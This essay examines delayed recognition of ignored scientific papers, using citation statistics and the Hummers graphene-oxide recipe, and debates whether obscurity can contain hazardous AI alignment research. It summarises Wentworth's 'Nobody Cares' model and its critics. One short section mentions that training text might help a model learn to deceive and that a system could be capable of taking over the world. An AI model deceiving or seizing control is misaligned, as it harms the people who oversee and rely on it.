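# How often neglected technical ideas return, and whether obscurity can contain hazardous AI research

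## Obscurity, secrecy and delayed recognition

Delayed recognition occurs when a publication receives few citations for years and then many. Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications and citations, call such a paper a sleeping beauty. The pattern matters to anyone who publishes a result and counts on few people reading it, as some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers do with theory that could help others build more powerful systems.

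*Preparation of Graphitic Oxide* (Hummers and Offeman, 1958), a single-page chemistry paper, is one of the most extreme sleeping beauties on record. It described a quicker and safer way to make a compound that chemists had known since 1859. The existing method took a week and carried a constant danger of explosion. A chemist stirred potassium chlorate gradually into graphite and strong acids while flushing out chlorine dioxide gas. Hummers and Offeman, who worked for a division of the National Lead Company, used sodium nitrate and potassium permanganate instead, kept the reaction below 45 °C and finished in under two hours. Hummers already had a patent on the process.

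For decades, few papers cited the 1958 page that described the Hummers method. In 2004, researchers first peeled graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, from graphite. Laboratories then wanted graphene in large quantities, and the Hummers method came into wide use, according to the article *Graphene oxide liquid crystals*. In *The chemistry of graphene oxide*, Dreyer, Park and colleagues (2009) described the oxide as a promising route to mass-producing modified graphene and listed the Hummers method among three recipes that chemists still used with little change.

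Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, found that yearly citations of Hummers and Offeman's paper began to rise sharply in 2007, 49 years after publication. They scored 22.4 million papers with a beauty coefficient, which rises with the length of a paper's neglect and the height of its later citation peak. Hummers and Offeman's paper scored 10,769, second only to a 1906 paper on adsorption.

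Chemists still knew the recipe in the meantime. Dreyer and colleagues mention that by the late 1990s Anton Lerf and coworkers, who were working out the structure of the oxide, were using a modified version of it to make their material. The low citation count therefore reflected a small number of users, which grew when graphene gave many more people a reason to look at the recipe.

The rate at which ignored papers are rediscovered is a starting point for estimating how likely a hazardous AI idea is to resurface after being published and ignored, but it may well be too low. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP quotes Anthony van Raan, the Dutch physicist who coined the term "sleeping beauty", as saying that the great majority of unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed because they are simply not interesting. But a result that is dangerous because it would help people build something is, almost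 by definition, interesting to the people who build.

### Hazardous information, and two ways to guard it

The usual term for the danger is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separated data hazards, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates the risk without detailed specifications. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

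Theory about AI mostly raises the second kind of worry. Capability-relevant theory is theory that could help someone build a more powerful AI system, whatever its author intended. A mathematician who wants to predict when a network will misbehave might explain how it learns, and an engineer might use the same explanation to train a stronger network on less data. Such work is an information hazard to the extent that stronger systems, or their earlier arrival, would do harm.

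An author who worries about this can rely on obscurity or secrecy. Obscurity protects an openly available result only because few people notice it, while secrecy involves deliberately withholding a result or restricting who sees it. Hummers and Offeman's recipe was fairly obscure for half a century but not secret, since it had been published in a leading chemistry journal and in a patent.

Obscurity can protect against misuse. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, gathered the main arguments about information hazards and warned against assuming that people know whatever they could look up. One of its examples is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules. Anyone could have done this for years, but cases came all at once when the idea got publicity. According to Bostrom, publicity matters because someone who wants to do harm has to search through a vast range of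 possible methods, and anything that points to a potent one shortens the search. He calls this an attention hazard, and it exists even when the information is already in the open literature.

His argument also implies that a single pointer may be enough to end obscurity. Scholars routinely produce such pointers with no bad intent. Bibliometricians call one a "prince", meaning a later paper that cites a sleeping beauty and brings others to it.

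An author who keeps a result secret can still publish it later, but cannot make it secret again after publishing it, even obscurely. Nonlinear lists this asymmetry as a reason for caution, along with the possibility that harmless information becomes dangerous as technology advances. Its summary includes horsepox, an extinct virus that researchers recreated by synthesising its DNA from a published sequence. The sequence was of little use to anyone who could not synthesise DNA on that scale.

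Secrecy cuts researchers off from outside criticism, and a clumsy attempt at concealment can alert an adversary that the idea is valuable.

### What a citation count measures

A citation is an entry in one publication's reference list that points to another publication. Ke and colleagues describe citations as units of credit that scientists give to one another's work, and note that universities and funders use them in hiring, promotion and grants. Citations are also useful for studying neglect, because each one is public, dated evidence that some author knew of the older work by then. With databases that go back to 1900, a researcher can plot yearly citations for millions of papers and look for those whose counts stayed flat and then rose.

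Citation counts are a rough measure of attention, and they mostly underestimate it. At one count, the publisher's page for Hummers and Offeman's article showed 26,571 citing articles, and 106,696 full-text downloads since November 2008 alone. Some people surely downloaded it more than once, but many readers never write a paper, or write one without citing the source. Counts of citations between papers also miss inventors, so van Raan (2017), in *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, searched patent documents for citations to sleeping beauties.

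A finding can also attract attention long before researchers can use it. Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent recalled in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* that geneticists talked about the finding a great deal but could do little with it for eight years. They thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, the same in every organism, that could not carry information. At a 1950 symposium on fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery's result more than a passing mention. By 1952 chemists had disproved the old view of DNA, and an experiment by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase that supported the same conclusion as Avery's convinced the field within months.

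An idea that nobody can build on yet is safe, even if many people have read it, until progress elsewhere makes it usable.

### The history of the concept

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, opened the discussion in 1970 with an essay asking whether Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity in peas would have waited 35 years for recognition if scientists had had a citation index. Two years later, Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. On this view, Mendel's work was neglected because biologists of the 1860s could not connect his hereditary units to what they already knew. Stent thought it irrelevant that Mendel was an unknown monk in an out-of-the-way monastery. The disagreement matters for obscurity because better search tools will end neglect caused by poor publicity, while neglect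 caused by prematurity lasts until the field catches up.

Garfield returned to the subject in a 1980 article that introduced the phrase "delayed recognition". He pursued it for two decades but became less enthusiastic. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) concluded that real cases exist but are rare, and that scientists cite nearly all significant research within three to five years. That same year, van Raan (2004) gave such papers the name that stuck in *Sleeping Beauties in science*. He set limits for the length and depth of a paper's "sleep" and for the strength of its awakening, then searched some 20 million articles for papers that met them. A decade later, Ke and colleagues argued that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because papers fall along a continuous scale with no break between the neglected classics and the rest. The two conclusions conflict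 less than they seem to, because the rarity of sleeping beauties on a continuous scale depends on the threshold used to define them.

Garfield's 1980 article itself went through something close to delayed recognition. In *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) found that other researchers had cited it only ten times by the end of 2004, while Garfield had cited it 20 times, mostly in a magazine he owned and edited. Outside interest picked up after van Raan's paper appeared, and Mir and Ausloos date the awakening to 2007, the first of four years in which the article drew a total of 20 citations. They rightly call this feeble. The weakest awakening that van Raan counted in 2004 required 21 citations in four years, so on a strict reading Garfield's article falls one citation short.

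The case also shows how imprecise citation counts are. A search for the article in September 2025 found 45 citations in the database Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar.

Van Raan's 2004 paper, which was short and listed three references, did not cite Garfield's article, though he cited it elsewhere that year. About three quarters of the later works that cite Garfield's article also cite van Raan's paper. Van Raan's paper seems to have made the subject popular and led readers back to Garfield's, although citing both does not prove which one a person read first. Mir and Ausloos give much of the credit to the vivid name.

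### How an ignored idea reaches people who would misuse it

A published idea that went unnoticed can reach a dangerous user if someone revives it, rediscovers it independently or uses it without publicizing it. Obscurity mainly affects revival.

Revival occurs when someone finds an idea's original publication and uses it, as the graphene chemists did with the 1958 recipe. A dormant paper is one that currently gets little or no attention, whether or not anyone ever takes it up. The fewer people who know of such a paper, the less likely it is that someone who could use it will find it. Citations record revival better than the other ways an idea can return, because academic users normally say where they got a method.

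Obscurity does not prevent independent rediscovery, because people who work an idea out for themselves do not need to find the original paper. Stent described the common view that if Dr. A had not discovered a fact today, Dr. B would discover it tomorrow, though his aim was to dispute the contrast with art that people draw from it. Rediscovery can take decades, however. The chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids in 1914–16, but the authorities of the day thought it ridiculous, and nobody rediscovered it until the 1950s. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, proposed a category for discoveries that, in hindsight, could have been made earlier, and gave the discovery of sex in bacteria as their example. Rediscovery therefore limits what any protection can achieve, but protection may still be of some use for decades.

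These two routes can look identical in a citation database. The most extreme case in van Raan's 2004 search was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with a symmetry between types of particles. No one else cited it for ten years, and then it collected 64 citations in four years. A 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski brought it to attention, but Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon before a colleague remembered Romans's paper. The colleague probably remembered it because Romans had written it at the same institute in Santa Barbara. Polchinski then added the citation.

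If the colleague had not remembered Romans's paper, the physics would still have returned, and the paper might still count as one that nobody took up. Statistics on sleeping beauties therefore include some returns that obscurity could not have prevented. They also omit rediscoveries that nobody traced to an earlier paper.

Quiet use, in which someone finds a publication and uses it without citing it, is the hardest of the three to study. Bostrom notes that exclusive information is central to many firms' business, and that they guard it with non-disclosure agreements, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. A company that found a valuable training method in a forgotten paper would have the same motives for keeping quiet. Obscurity still gives some protection, because the company's researchers must first come across the paper. But one reader at a laboratory able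 to use the method is enough, and that use would leave the paper's citation count at zero.

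## The argument for relying on low attention

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people intend. According to John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, the hard and useful parts of this work are largely about understanding intelligence, which also helps people who only want to build more powerful systems. On 27 July 2022 he posted *Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. He argued that most theorists can publish without much worry because hardly anyone who builds AI will pay attention. He was not very confident in this "Nobody Cares" model and asked readers to argue with him, and one persuaded him to change his mind on an important point.

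### The "Nobody Cares" model

Wentworth began by arguing that most research gets little use. He estimated that the median number of citations, excluding self-citations, is roughly zero, and that the median number of people who try to use a result is also zero. He thought most people who cite a paper have only noticed that it is vaguely relevant to their own work. He offered no data for these claims. But if he is right, an author who doesn't put much effort into publicity will in effect share a result with a few friends and colleagues.

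He also made the argument in terms of a reproduction rate, like that of a disease. An idea's rate, R, is the average number of people each person who learns it tells, and he thought it was normally below one. If n people initially read a paper, the expected number who ever learn the idea is n + nR + nR² + …, which equals n/(1 − R) when R is below one. With ten initial readers, the expected total is 20 people at a rate of 0.5 and 100 at a rate of 0.9. Once the rate reaches one, the sum has no limit and the idea can spread through a whole field.

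Wentworth attributed the low rate to the gap between theory and practice. Most theoretical ideas do little when tried, including many that sound good to intelligent people. The ones that work usually take months to apply and often need further insights or components that do not exist yet. People who train AI systems know this, so they ignore theory until they see evidence that it works. Wentworth thought they were right to, especially in machine learning, where clever ideas that fail are unusually common.

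In a 2024 debate about publishing, another researcher said that batch normalisation and Adam, two standard tools for training neural networks, work well, but arguably not for the reasons people first tried them. The researcher also said that much ingenious work on Bayesian neural networks, which attach probabilities to a network's internal settings, turned out to be of little use. A practitioner who reads a hundred plausible theories still has to run experiments to learn which are true.

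A striking demonstration gets practitioners' attention because it shows that someone has already crossed the gap. A well-known author can get attention sooner, since people will read their theory before anyone has tested it. Wentworth expected theory without a famous author or a demonstration to spread very slowly or not at all. The gap would also delay a reader who had found the paper and wanted to use it, which obscurity alone would not do.

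### The limits Wentworth set

Wentworth meant the model for authors who publish no striking demonstrations, have little reputation outside alignment, and produce nothing that would directly and immediately make AI much more capable.

An author has to keep meeting these conditions for years, because old papers stay online and a researcher who later becomes famous or unveils a working system will send readers back to them. Wentworth concluded that anyone relying on obscurity should commit in advance to staying uninteresting until it is clear that the earlier work is harmless. He expected this to require little sacrifice in most cases, because most old theory turns out never to have mattered for capabilities. The commitment restricts an author mainly when the work was important, which is also when the author has most to gain by breaking it.

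A published result also has no other protection if obscurity fails. Any paper may find a few readers, and if its result directly improves AI systems, those few can build a demonstration that attracts everyone else. For such results, Wentworth wanted no outsiders to try the idea, so he recommended not publishing and perhaps telling nobody. He expected most secrecy to last only until the author had tested the idea on a small case. Conjecture, an AI company, published a formal non-disclosure policy two days after Wentworth's recommendation.

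All this assumes that an author can recognise a dangerous result before publishing most of what leads to it. One commenter doubted that. A theorist works in small steps, and at nearly every step the work's usefulness looks doubtful, so the theorist publishes. Eventually one more insight combines with the earlier ones to plainly advance capabilities. The theorist withholds it, but 95% of the insights are already public, and another researcher can supply the rest without noticing the danger.

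Wentworth replied that he roughly guessed publishing 95% of the insights behind a system would cut the average time before an outsider built it by about 10%, and publishing all of them without a demonstration would cut it by about 20%. He compared the work to a software library, saying that nobody uses one that is 95% complete and few people find a complete one that nobody has demonstrated, so most programmers start from scratch.

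The comparison works best where starting from scratch takes little effort. A competent programmer can usually rewrite a library, but decades passed before anyone rediscovered Polanyi's theory of gas adsorption. Where an idea is that hard to work out again, finding the original could save far more than a fifth of the time. Wentworth did accept the core of the objection, which is that if his work proves useful for alignment at all, it is also more likely to be useful for capabilities. He would therefore most regret publishing in the cases where he had succeeded.

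### A literature that is hard to search

Two years before Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, asked alignment researchers to agree on which results to publish and what to do with the others. Kosoy explained in the comments that the aim was to keep the others from the wider AI research community, not the general public. Obscurity would therefore have to hide these results from the readers best equipped to understand them.

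One commenter thought obscurity could contain hazardous AI research because AI mathematics is very broad and hard to search. A roommate estimated that NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, receives more papers than anyone could read before the next one. Even people close to an idea often miss it. As an example, the commenter mentioned the long delay between the earliest papers on neural networks and backpropagation, the method now used to train them. The commenter also said that the right three sentences from a time traveller would have saved months of their own theoretical work.

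The time traveller example also counts against obscurity, since an obscure paper might contain those three sentences.

The same commenter suggested that research could be published yet remain little known. Facts about nuclear weapons tend to be either secret or well known to people interested in the subject, whereas AI has many public papers with about five citations. A researcher with a mildly worrying result could try to keep it obscure by publishing under a pseudonym, or by publishing normally and not advertising it. Others in the thread objected that software that compares writing styles might one day unmask the pseudonyms, and that if people discovered an attempt to hide a paper, the discovery would draw attention to it. Another participant suspected that most citations to little-known papers come from people who already know the author. If so, such a paper brings in few new collaborators,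 and its author could get the same feedback by sharing it privately.

The thread also contains a warning from the history of nuclear secrecy. In 1979 the US Department of Energy tried to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Morland, an activist against nuclear weapons, had put most of it together from easily available sources, and the most helpful drawings came from the *Encyclopedia Americana*. The government's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had printed some of the supposed secrets a few years earlier. Many people must have seen those pages without learning how to design a bomb, but Morland learned more from his sources because he had already decided what he wanted to find out.

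### Readers who know what they need

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a similar point about AI in reply to Wentworth. He was worried about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, not the many practitioners who follow whatever is popular. He imagined a world in which a train holds the speed record and an inventor wants to build the first rocket. The newspapers mostly cover faster trains, but the inventor is reading obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles because the rocket will not work without them.

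A low reproduction rate limits how far an idea spreads from person to person, but it offers no protection against a pioneering inventor who goes straight to the paper. Such an inventor also doesn't need to see a demonstration first.

Wentworth largely conceded the point. He already expected such pioneers to be the people who would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Very little technical work existed on his subject, abstraction, so a pioneer looking for it could easily find his. He also thought such a person could recognise a useful theory after studying it for a few days. He hoped anyone who found his work would also encounter the arguments about AI risk. Byrnes was not reassured, because he took useful ideas from writers such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker while ignoring what they wrote about alignment.

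Byrnes's ideal solution was to work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing any step along it. He admitted that this would be hard to do. A participant in Kosoy's thread had suggested a more modest version, in which researchers list the ingredients that powerful AI still lacks and judge each result by how far it supplies one. The participant noted that the list might itself be an information hazard.

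The pioneer objection matters only if valuable ideas can go unused for years. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, conceded that this is rather rare for technologies with extreme profit potential, but he gave examples of sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. The rarity of overlooked breakthroughs is only partly reassuring to a theorist, because a pioneer may need just a component. In a separate discussion in 2023, one participant gave the example of theoretical neuroscience, where a model of one part of the brain may do nothing impressive by itself and still be a step towards AI that works the way the brain does.

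That participant also agreed with Wentworth about ordinary readers. Someone has probably already proposed the next major approach to AI, and people ignored it because it looked implausible or confusing. An unknown person naming it does little harm, since unknown people make such claims all the time, but a prominent researcher naming it in a keynote speech might do a great deal of harm.

### Alignment work needs readers too

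Another commenter thought the model was self-defeating because alignment theory needs more attention. The theory helps only if the people who build AGI hear about it and use it. Other researchers must also build on it, and newcomers want to join a field in which they can earn recognition.

Wentworth answered that the right people can find a paper even if it isn't widely known. Alignment researchers who think carefully about the problem will ask questions such as how an AI's concepts correspond to human ones, and will look for work on them. People who are only racing towards AGI are less likely to ask those questions.

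This reply and Byrnes's objection both assume that readers who know what they need will find an obscure paper. Obscurity could then help one group and hinder the other only if the two needed different things. That may be true of a paper about how an AI's values drift over time. It is much less plausible for work on abstraction or learning, which Wentworth himself expected an AGI pioneer to seek out. The commenter also argued that some group might build an unsafe system without using obscure alignment research that it would have used if the research had been famous.

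A growing field also brings attention to its early papers. One commenter expected the alignment community to expand enormously within a decade. Later researchers would build on an early result in a long chain of papers, and somebody near the end of the chain might produce the demonstration, even if almost nobody still read the original. Wentworth granted that growth was "at least somewhat problematic" for his model, but thought some foundations could stay little known while practical tools spread.

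The commenter who predicted this growth still favoured working mostly in public. Private research is harder to collaborate on, and researchers who cannot show their work struggle to recruit colleagues and earn a living. The benefits of working in public might justify relying on obscurity even if it is a poor safeguard.

### AI systems as readers

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including papers that no person reads. One commenter who otherwise accepted the "Nobody Cares" model thought it does not apply here, because an AI system has time to read everything. Alignment research in the training data might help a model learn to deceive, but the commenter welcomed it on balance because it might also make models better at alignment research in particular.

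Another participant thought the effect was too small to worry about, because a system capable of taking over the world could work out the ideas for itself, and a small amount of text would not change its motives. That answers the worry about how a very powerful system would behave, but someone also asked whether the text might cause dangerous models to arrive some months sooner. A much less capable model could still point its user to a forgotten theorem, and researchers now use AI systems to search old literature and rederive results.

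### Repeating an idea that is already public

Wentworth thought it was usually fine to discuss an idea that someone had already discussed in public. One more mention adds little, and if the idea has not spread by now, that is strong evidence that it does not spread easily. He made an exception for people with a very large following.

*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) argued nearly the opposite, that alignment researchers should share ideas about AI only in private, with people they trust. Many more people work on building powerful AI than on making it safe, and they have more money, so a public idea will probably help the first group more. Leake saw being public as a matter of degree, so people should avoid pushing an idea from 85% to 87% of the way to being widely known. Leake added that labelling an idea dangerous still tells readers that it is powerful.

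Bostrom's notion of an attention hazard supports Leake here. *What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' summary of Bostrom's paper, gives his example of public debate about defending against viral attacks. Even if the debate reveals nothing new about viruses, it may suggest to an adversary that they are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

Wentworth's inference from an idea's failure to spread is also weaker than it looks. By his own account, practitioners ignore both good and bad theory until someone demonstrates it, so their lack of interest is weak evidence that the idea wouldn't work. That lack of interest may also end when circumstances change, as it did with the Hummers recipe. Still, this is a stronger objection to confidently predicting permanent neglect than to an unknown author mentioning the idea once more.

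Leake regarded even a small push in the wrong direction as a reason not to publish. One critic replied that the sizes of the effects on capabilities and safety work matter. Suppose that capabilities researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by less than 10%. If not publishing slowed safety work by 50%, the proportional effect would be much larger.

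The 50% was an assumption, and the calculation treats researchers' contributions as roughly interchangeable. Someone else in the debate objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and helped OpenAI turn text predictors into useful products. The critic doubted that this example supported the objection. Leake later explained that the post was meant to make people consider whether to publish, and listed several kinds of mostly theoretical work, including decision theory, as generally good to publish.

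### Claims that evidence can test

The "Nobody Cares" model implies that a paper which attracts little attention in its first years will rarely attract much later. Citation databases contain enough old papers to measure how often such papers gain attention later. The rate for methods and theories that people can build on matters more here than the average over all papers. However, no citation study can determine how much danger is worth accepting for faster alignment research.

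If Wentworth is right about what ends neglect, most awakenings should happen after a demonstration or after a well-known author intervenes. If Byrnes is right, some should begin with a specialist looking for anything that might solve a particular problem. The histories of individual papers can help tell these cases apart.

Comparing machine learning with other fields would help assess Wentworth's claim that it is especially hard on untested theory, as would checking whether old machine-learning ideas stayed neglected or returned once there was enough computing power and data to use them. His guess that full publication shortens an outsider's work by only a fifth is harder to check, but the time that independent rediscovery usually takes gives a rough indication. The claim that AI mathematics is too broad to search was about human readers in 2020. Researchers can test it again with AI systems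 by giving them a problem and seeing whether they find the obscure paper that solves it.

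## How often ignored papers are taken up later

An ignored paper usually stays ignored, much as John Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model predicts. Of physics, chemistry and engineering papers that drew at most one citation a year for a decade, two to four in every 10,000 averaged at least five a year over the next decade. The rate can change a hundredfold depending on how much neglect and later attention a researcher requires to count a case.

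### Thresholds for sleep and awakening

Anthony van Raan identifies sleeping beauties using four thresholds. The length of sleep is the number of years after publication in which a paper must go largely unnoticed. The depth of sleep is the highest average number of citations a year it may receive during that time. The awake period is the number of years after the sleep in which he measures citations, and the awake intensity is the lowest yearly average that qualifies as waking up. He excludes citations by a paper's own authors.

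In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) searched the Web of Science, a large citation database, using data from 1980 to 2013. His main search looked for papers that "slept" for ten years, with at most one citation a year, and were then "awake" for ten years, with at least five a year. Papers had to be published by 1994 to leave twenty years of data.

| Field | Papers that slept for ten years | Papers that then woke | Rate |
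|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,660 |
| Chemistry | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,410 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,150 |

Sleep in this sense is common, and most physicists would have written papers this obscure without intending to. The database added about 75,000 physics papers in 1980 and 118,000 in 1994, which suggests very roughly 1.4 million over the fifteen years, so around seven in ten slept.

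Uncited papers were far less likely than the rest to be taken up later. Of 330,189 physics papers with no citations in ten years, three then began to be cited often. Van Raan also searched for papers with at most one citation every two years, and subtracting his counts from one another gives the rate for each level of early attention.

| Citations in the first ten years | Physics papers | Papers that then woke | Rate |
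|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330,189 | 3 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 515,632 | 122 | 1 in 4,230 |
| 6 to 10 | 189,712 | 264 | 1 in 719 |

Three cases are too few to estimate the top rate precisely, but the trend is steep. About two thirds of the physics sleeping beauties already had six to ten citations when they woke. Perhaps the early citers passed those papers on to others, as in Wentworth's comparison with a disease, or perhaps a few early citations are a sign that a paper is useful. The counts fit both explanations. Avoiding early citers would help an author keep a paper obscure if they spread it, but would do much less if they only reveal its usefulness.

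The count also falls quickly as the citation threshold for an awakening rises. Only 41 of the 389 physics papers averaged ten or more citations a year in their second decade, seven averaged 20 or more, and none averaged 50.

A longer sleep lowers the odds too. With a five-year sleep and the other settings unchanged, 1,801 of 1,522,091 physics papers woke, or about 12 in 10,000. After ten years of sleep the rate was just under 4 in 10,000. In 2004, van Raan had already summed up this pattern in a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

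N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of sleep, c_s measures citations during the sleep and c_w measures citations after it. If the other terms stay fixed, doubling s divides the number of sleeping beauties by about 6.5, while doubling c_w divides it by nearly 100. He also found that the length of sleep matters less for papers in a lighter sleep, with one to two citations a year. The formula applies the same exponent to s for all papers, so it misses this difference and is best read as a rough summary.

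Under a power law like this one, each extra year of neglect lowers a paper's odds of waking by a smaller percentage than the year before. Going from ten years of sleep to eleven would cut the number of papers that wake by about 23%, and going from 30 to 31 would cut it by less than 9%. Van Raan fitted the formula to sleeps of five to ten years, so extending it to 30 is speculative. But nothing in it suggests an age after which a dormant paper is safe because it can no longer wake.

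### The beauty coefficient

Any set of thresholds excludes near misses. To avoid thresholds, Ke and colleagues compared each paper's citation history with a straight line.

Let cₜ be the number of citations a paper receives at age t, in years. Let tₘ be the age at which its yearly citations peak, and cₘ the number it receives in that year. The line runs from the paper's citations in its year of publication, c₀, up to the peak:

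ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / tₘ

The beauty coefficient adds up how far the paper falls short of the line each year until the peak:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0 to tₘ

Dividing by cₜ shrinks the contribution of any year in which the paper already had several citations. The "max" prevents division by zero in years with no citations.

Suppose a paper has no citations from age 0 to age 8, four at age 9 and a peak of 20 at age 10. The line rises by two citations a year. At age 8 the line is at 16 and the paper has no citations, so that year adds 16 to the score. Ages 0 to 8 together add 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 16 = 72. At age 9 the line is at 18 and the paper has four citations, so that year adds (18 − 4) / 4 = 3.5. The peak year always adds zero, so B is 75.5.

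A paper that peaks at age 1 has B = 0 however many citations it gets, because the line joins its only two points. Steady growth up to the peak also gives zero. An early surge can give a negative score, as it did for 6.56% of the papers that Ke and colleagues took from the Web of Science.

They dated the awakening with the same line. It is the age, up to the peak, at which the paper's citation curve lies furthest from the line, with the distance at each age given by

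dₜ = |(cₘ − c₀)t − tₘcₜ + tₘc₀| / √((cₘ − c₀)² + tₘ²)

In the example, the numerator of this fraction is 160 at age 8 and 140 at age 9, and the denominator never changes. The awakening therefore comes at age 8, the last year before citations start to climb.

If a paper has no citations before its peak, the formula reduces to B = cₘ(tₘ − 1) / 2. A paper that receives seven citations at age 11, after ten years with none, therefore has B = 35. This puts it in the top 1% of the papers that Ke and colleagues scored, where the cutoff is 33.21. Van Raan's main search would exclude the same paper unless it later collected dozens more citations.

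The coefficient also does not count citations after the peak. A paper that drew seven citations in one year and was never cited again would score the same as a paper that drew seven every year from then on. Older papers have also had more time to build up a high score, so Ke and colleagues advised care in comparing papers of different ages or fields.

*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) uses Ke and colleagues' coefficient to test whether papers that open new areas of research are recognized late. Both studies score only papers with at least one citation. This rule excluded 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in Ke and colleagues' copy of the Web of Science, so their distribution leaves out the most ignored third of the literature.

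### Whether delayed recognition is rare

Glänzel and Garfield based their claim that delayed recognition is rare on about 450,000 papers from 1980. Only 60 of them, or 1.3 in 10,000, were neglected at first and highly cited later.

The figures came from a longer 2003 study, *Better Late Than Never?*, by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs. They counted a paper as neglected if it had at most one citation by the end of 1982, and as highly cited if it then reached at least 50 citations by 2000 and ten times the average for its journal. Sixty papers met both criteria. When they instead defined neglect as at most two citations by the end of 1984, only 16 did. One soil science paper introduced a model of how soil holds water that became standard in the study of groundwater. It had no citations by the end of 1982, eight by the end of 1984 and 1,151 by 2000, so it met the first definition of neglect but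 not the second.

The journal requirement also removed some candidates. With a simple minimum of 100 later citations instead, 77 papers qualified under the three-year rule and 29 under the five-year rule.

High sleeping-beauty scores are uncommon, although Ke and colleagues argue from the continuous spread of scores that sleeping beauties are not exceptional. Of the 22.4 million papers, about 224,000 scored at least 33.21, and only 1,000 reached 317.93. Ke and colleagues also wrote that the vast majority of papers have low scores.

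Their new contribution was to test whether chance could explain the high scores. They built two artificial histories of physics from the journals of the American Physical Society. In the first, they shuffled citations at random but kept papers in chronological order. The highest score this produced was 30, whereas a real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. In the second, new papers tended to cite papers that already had many citations, a pattern that explains much of the inequality in citations. This also produced far lower scores than the real record, because a paper that is ignored at first is unlikely to gain many citations later under this process.

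Chance may still play a part. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation of scientists who cite at random. One simulated paper went unnoticed for ten years and then drew more and more citations, although the model gave it no hidden merit to discover. According to an abstract that Garfield (2006) circulated to a mailing list, Burrell argued in 2005 that an awakening could simply be luck.

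Both results can be right about different papers. Luck may well explain many mild cases, such as a paper whose yearly citations rise from none to seven, but it explains extreme cases such as the Hummers recipe poorly.

Applying several definitions to the same papers shows how much the count of sleeping beauties depends on the definition. In *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, Ye and Bornmann (2016) followed 166,870 natural-science articles from their publication in 1980 until 2015. They found 3,456 "possible" sleeping beauties, about 2%, which had a citation peak in the later half of the record and more than 20 citations within four years around it. When they also required an early peak at least ten years before the late one, with at most two citations a year in between, 126 papers remained. Requiring a much steeper climb to the late peak left seven, so the loosest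 definition gave almost 500 times as many papers as the strictest.

Ke and colleagues set no score above which a paper becomes a sleeping beauty, so their work doesn't estimate how many exist. A popular account, Aghayeva's *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, nevertheless puts van Raan's 2004 rate at about 0.01% of papers and says that Ke and colleagues' work raised the estimate at least a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase would give 1%, and Ke and colleagues did use the top 1% of scores as a group when they compared papers, but that group contains 1% of papers by definition.

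Van Raan's 2004 figures for sleeping beauties varied widely with the criteria he used. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 had at most ten citations in their first ten years and then more than 20 in the next four. When he allowed up to 20 citations in those first ten years, he found another 311. With even looser criteria, he expected between 100 and 1,000 sleeping beauties a year.

Even these looser thresholds may be too strict for an author who wants nobody to use a result. Glänzel and colleagues found that, of the papers published in 1980 that had no citations in their first five years, roughly 30% had at least one by 2000, but only 0.3% had more than 15. Among all papers from 1980, 25% had more than 15.

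Papers that were first cited late usually received few citations. Those first cited in the sixth year after publication received, on average, about 10% as many citations as papers cited in their first year. Part of this gap arose because the late-cited papers had fewer years left to collect citations, but when Glänzel and colleagues adjusted for this, the figure rose only to 14%.

### Ignored papers that wake, and important papers that slept

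The share of ignored papers that later become important can be very different from the share of important papers that were once ignored. Van Raan measured the first by dividing the number of awakenings by the number of papers that slept. Stories about Mendel or the Hummers recipe bear on the second, because they begin with a success and look back.

Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, started with more than two million computer science papers from Microsoft Academic Search and kept the 178,383 that had at least 20 citations by 2011. They smoothed each paper's yearly citations with a five-year moving average and counted the paper as a sleeping beauty if the smoothed figure stayed below 20% of its peak for the first ten years. Of the 178,383 papers, 5,086 (2.85%) met this definition.

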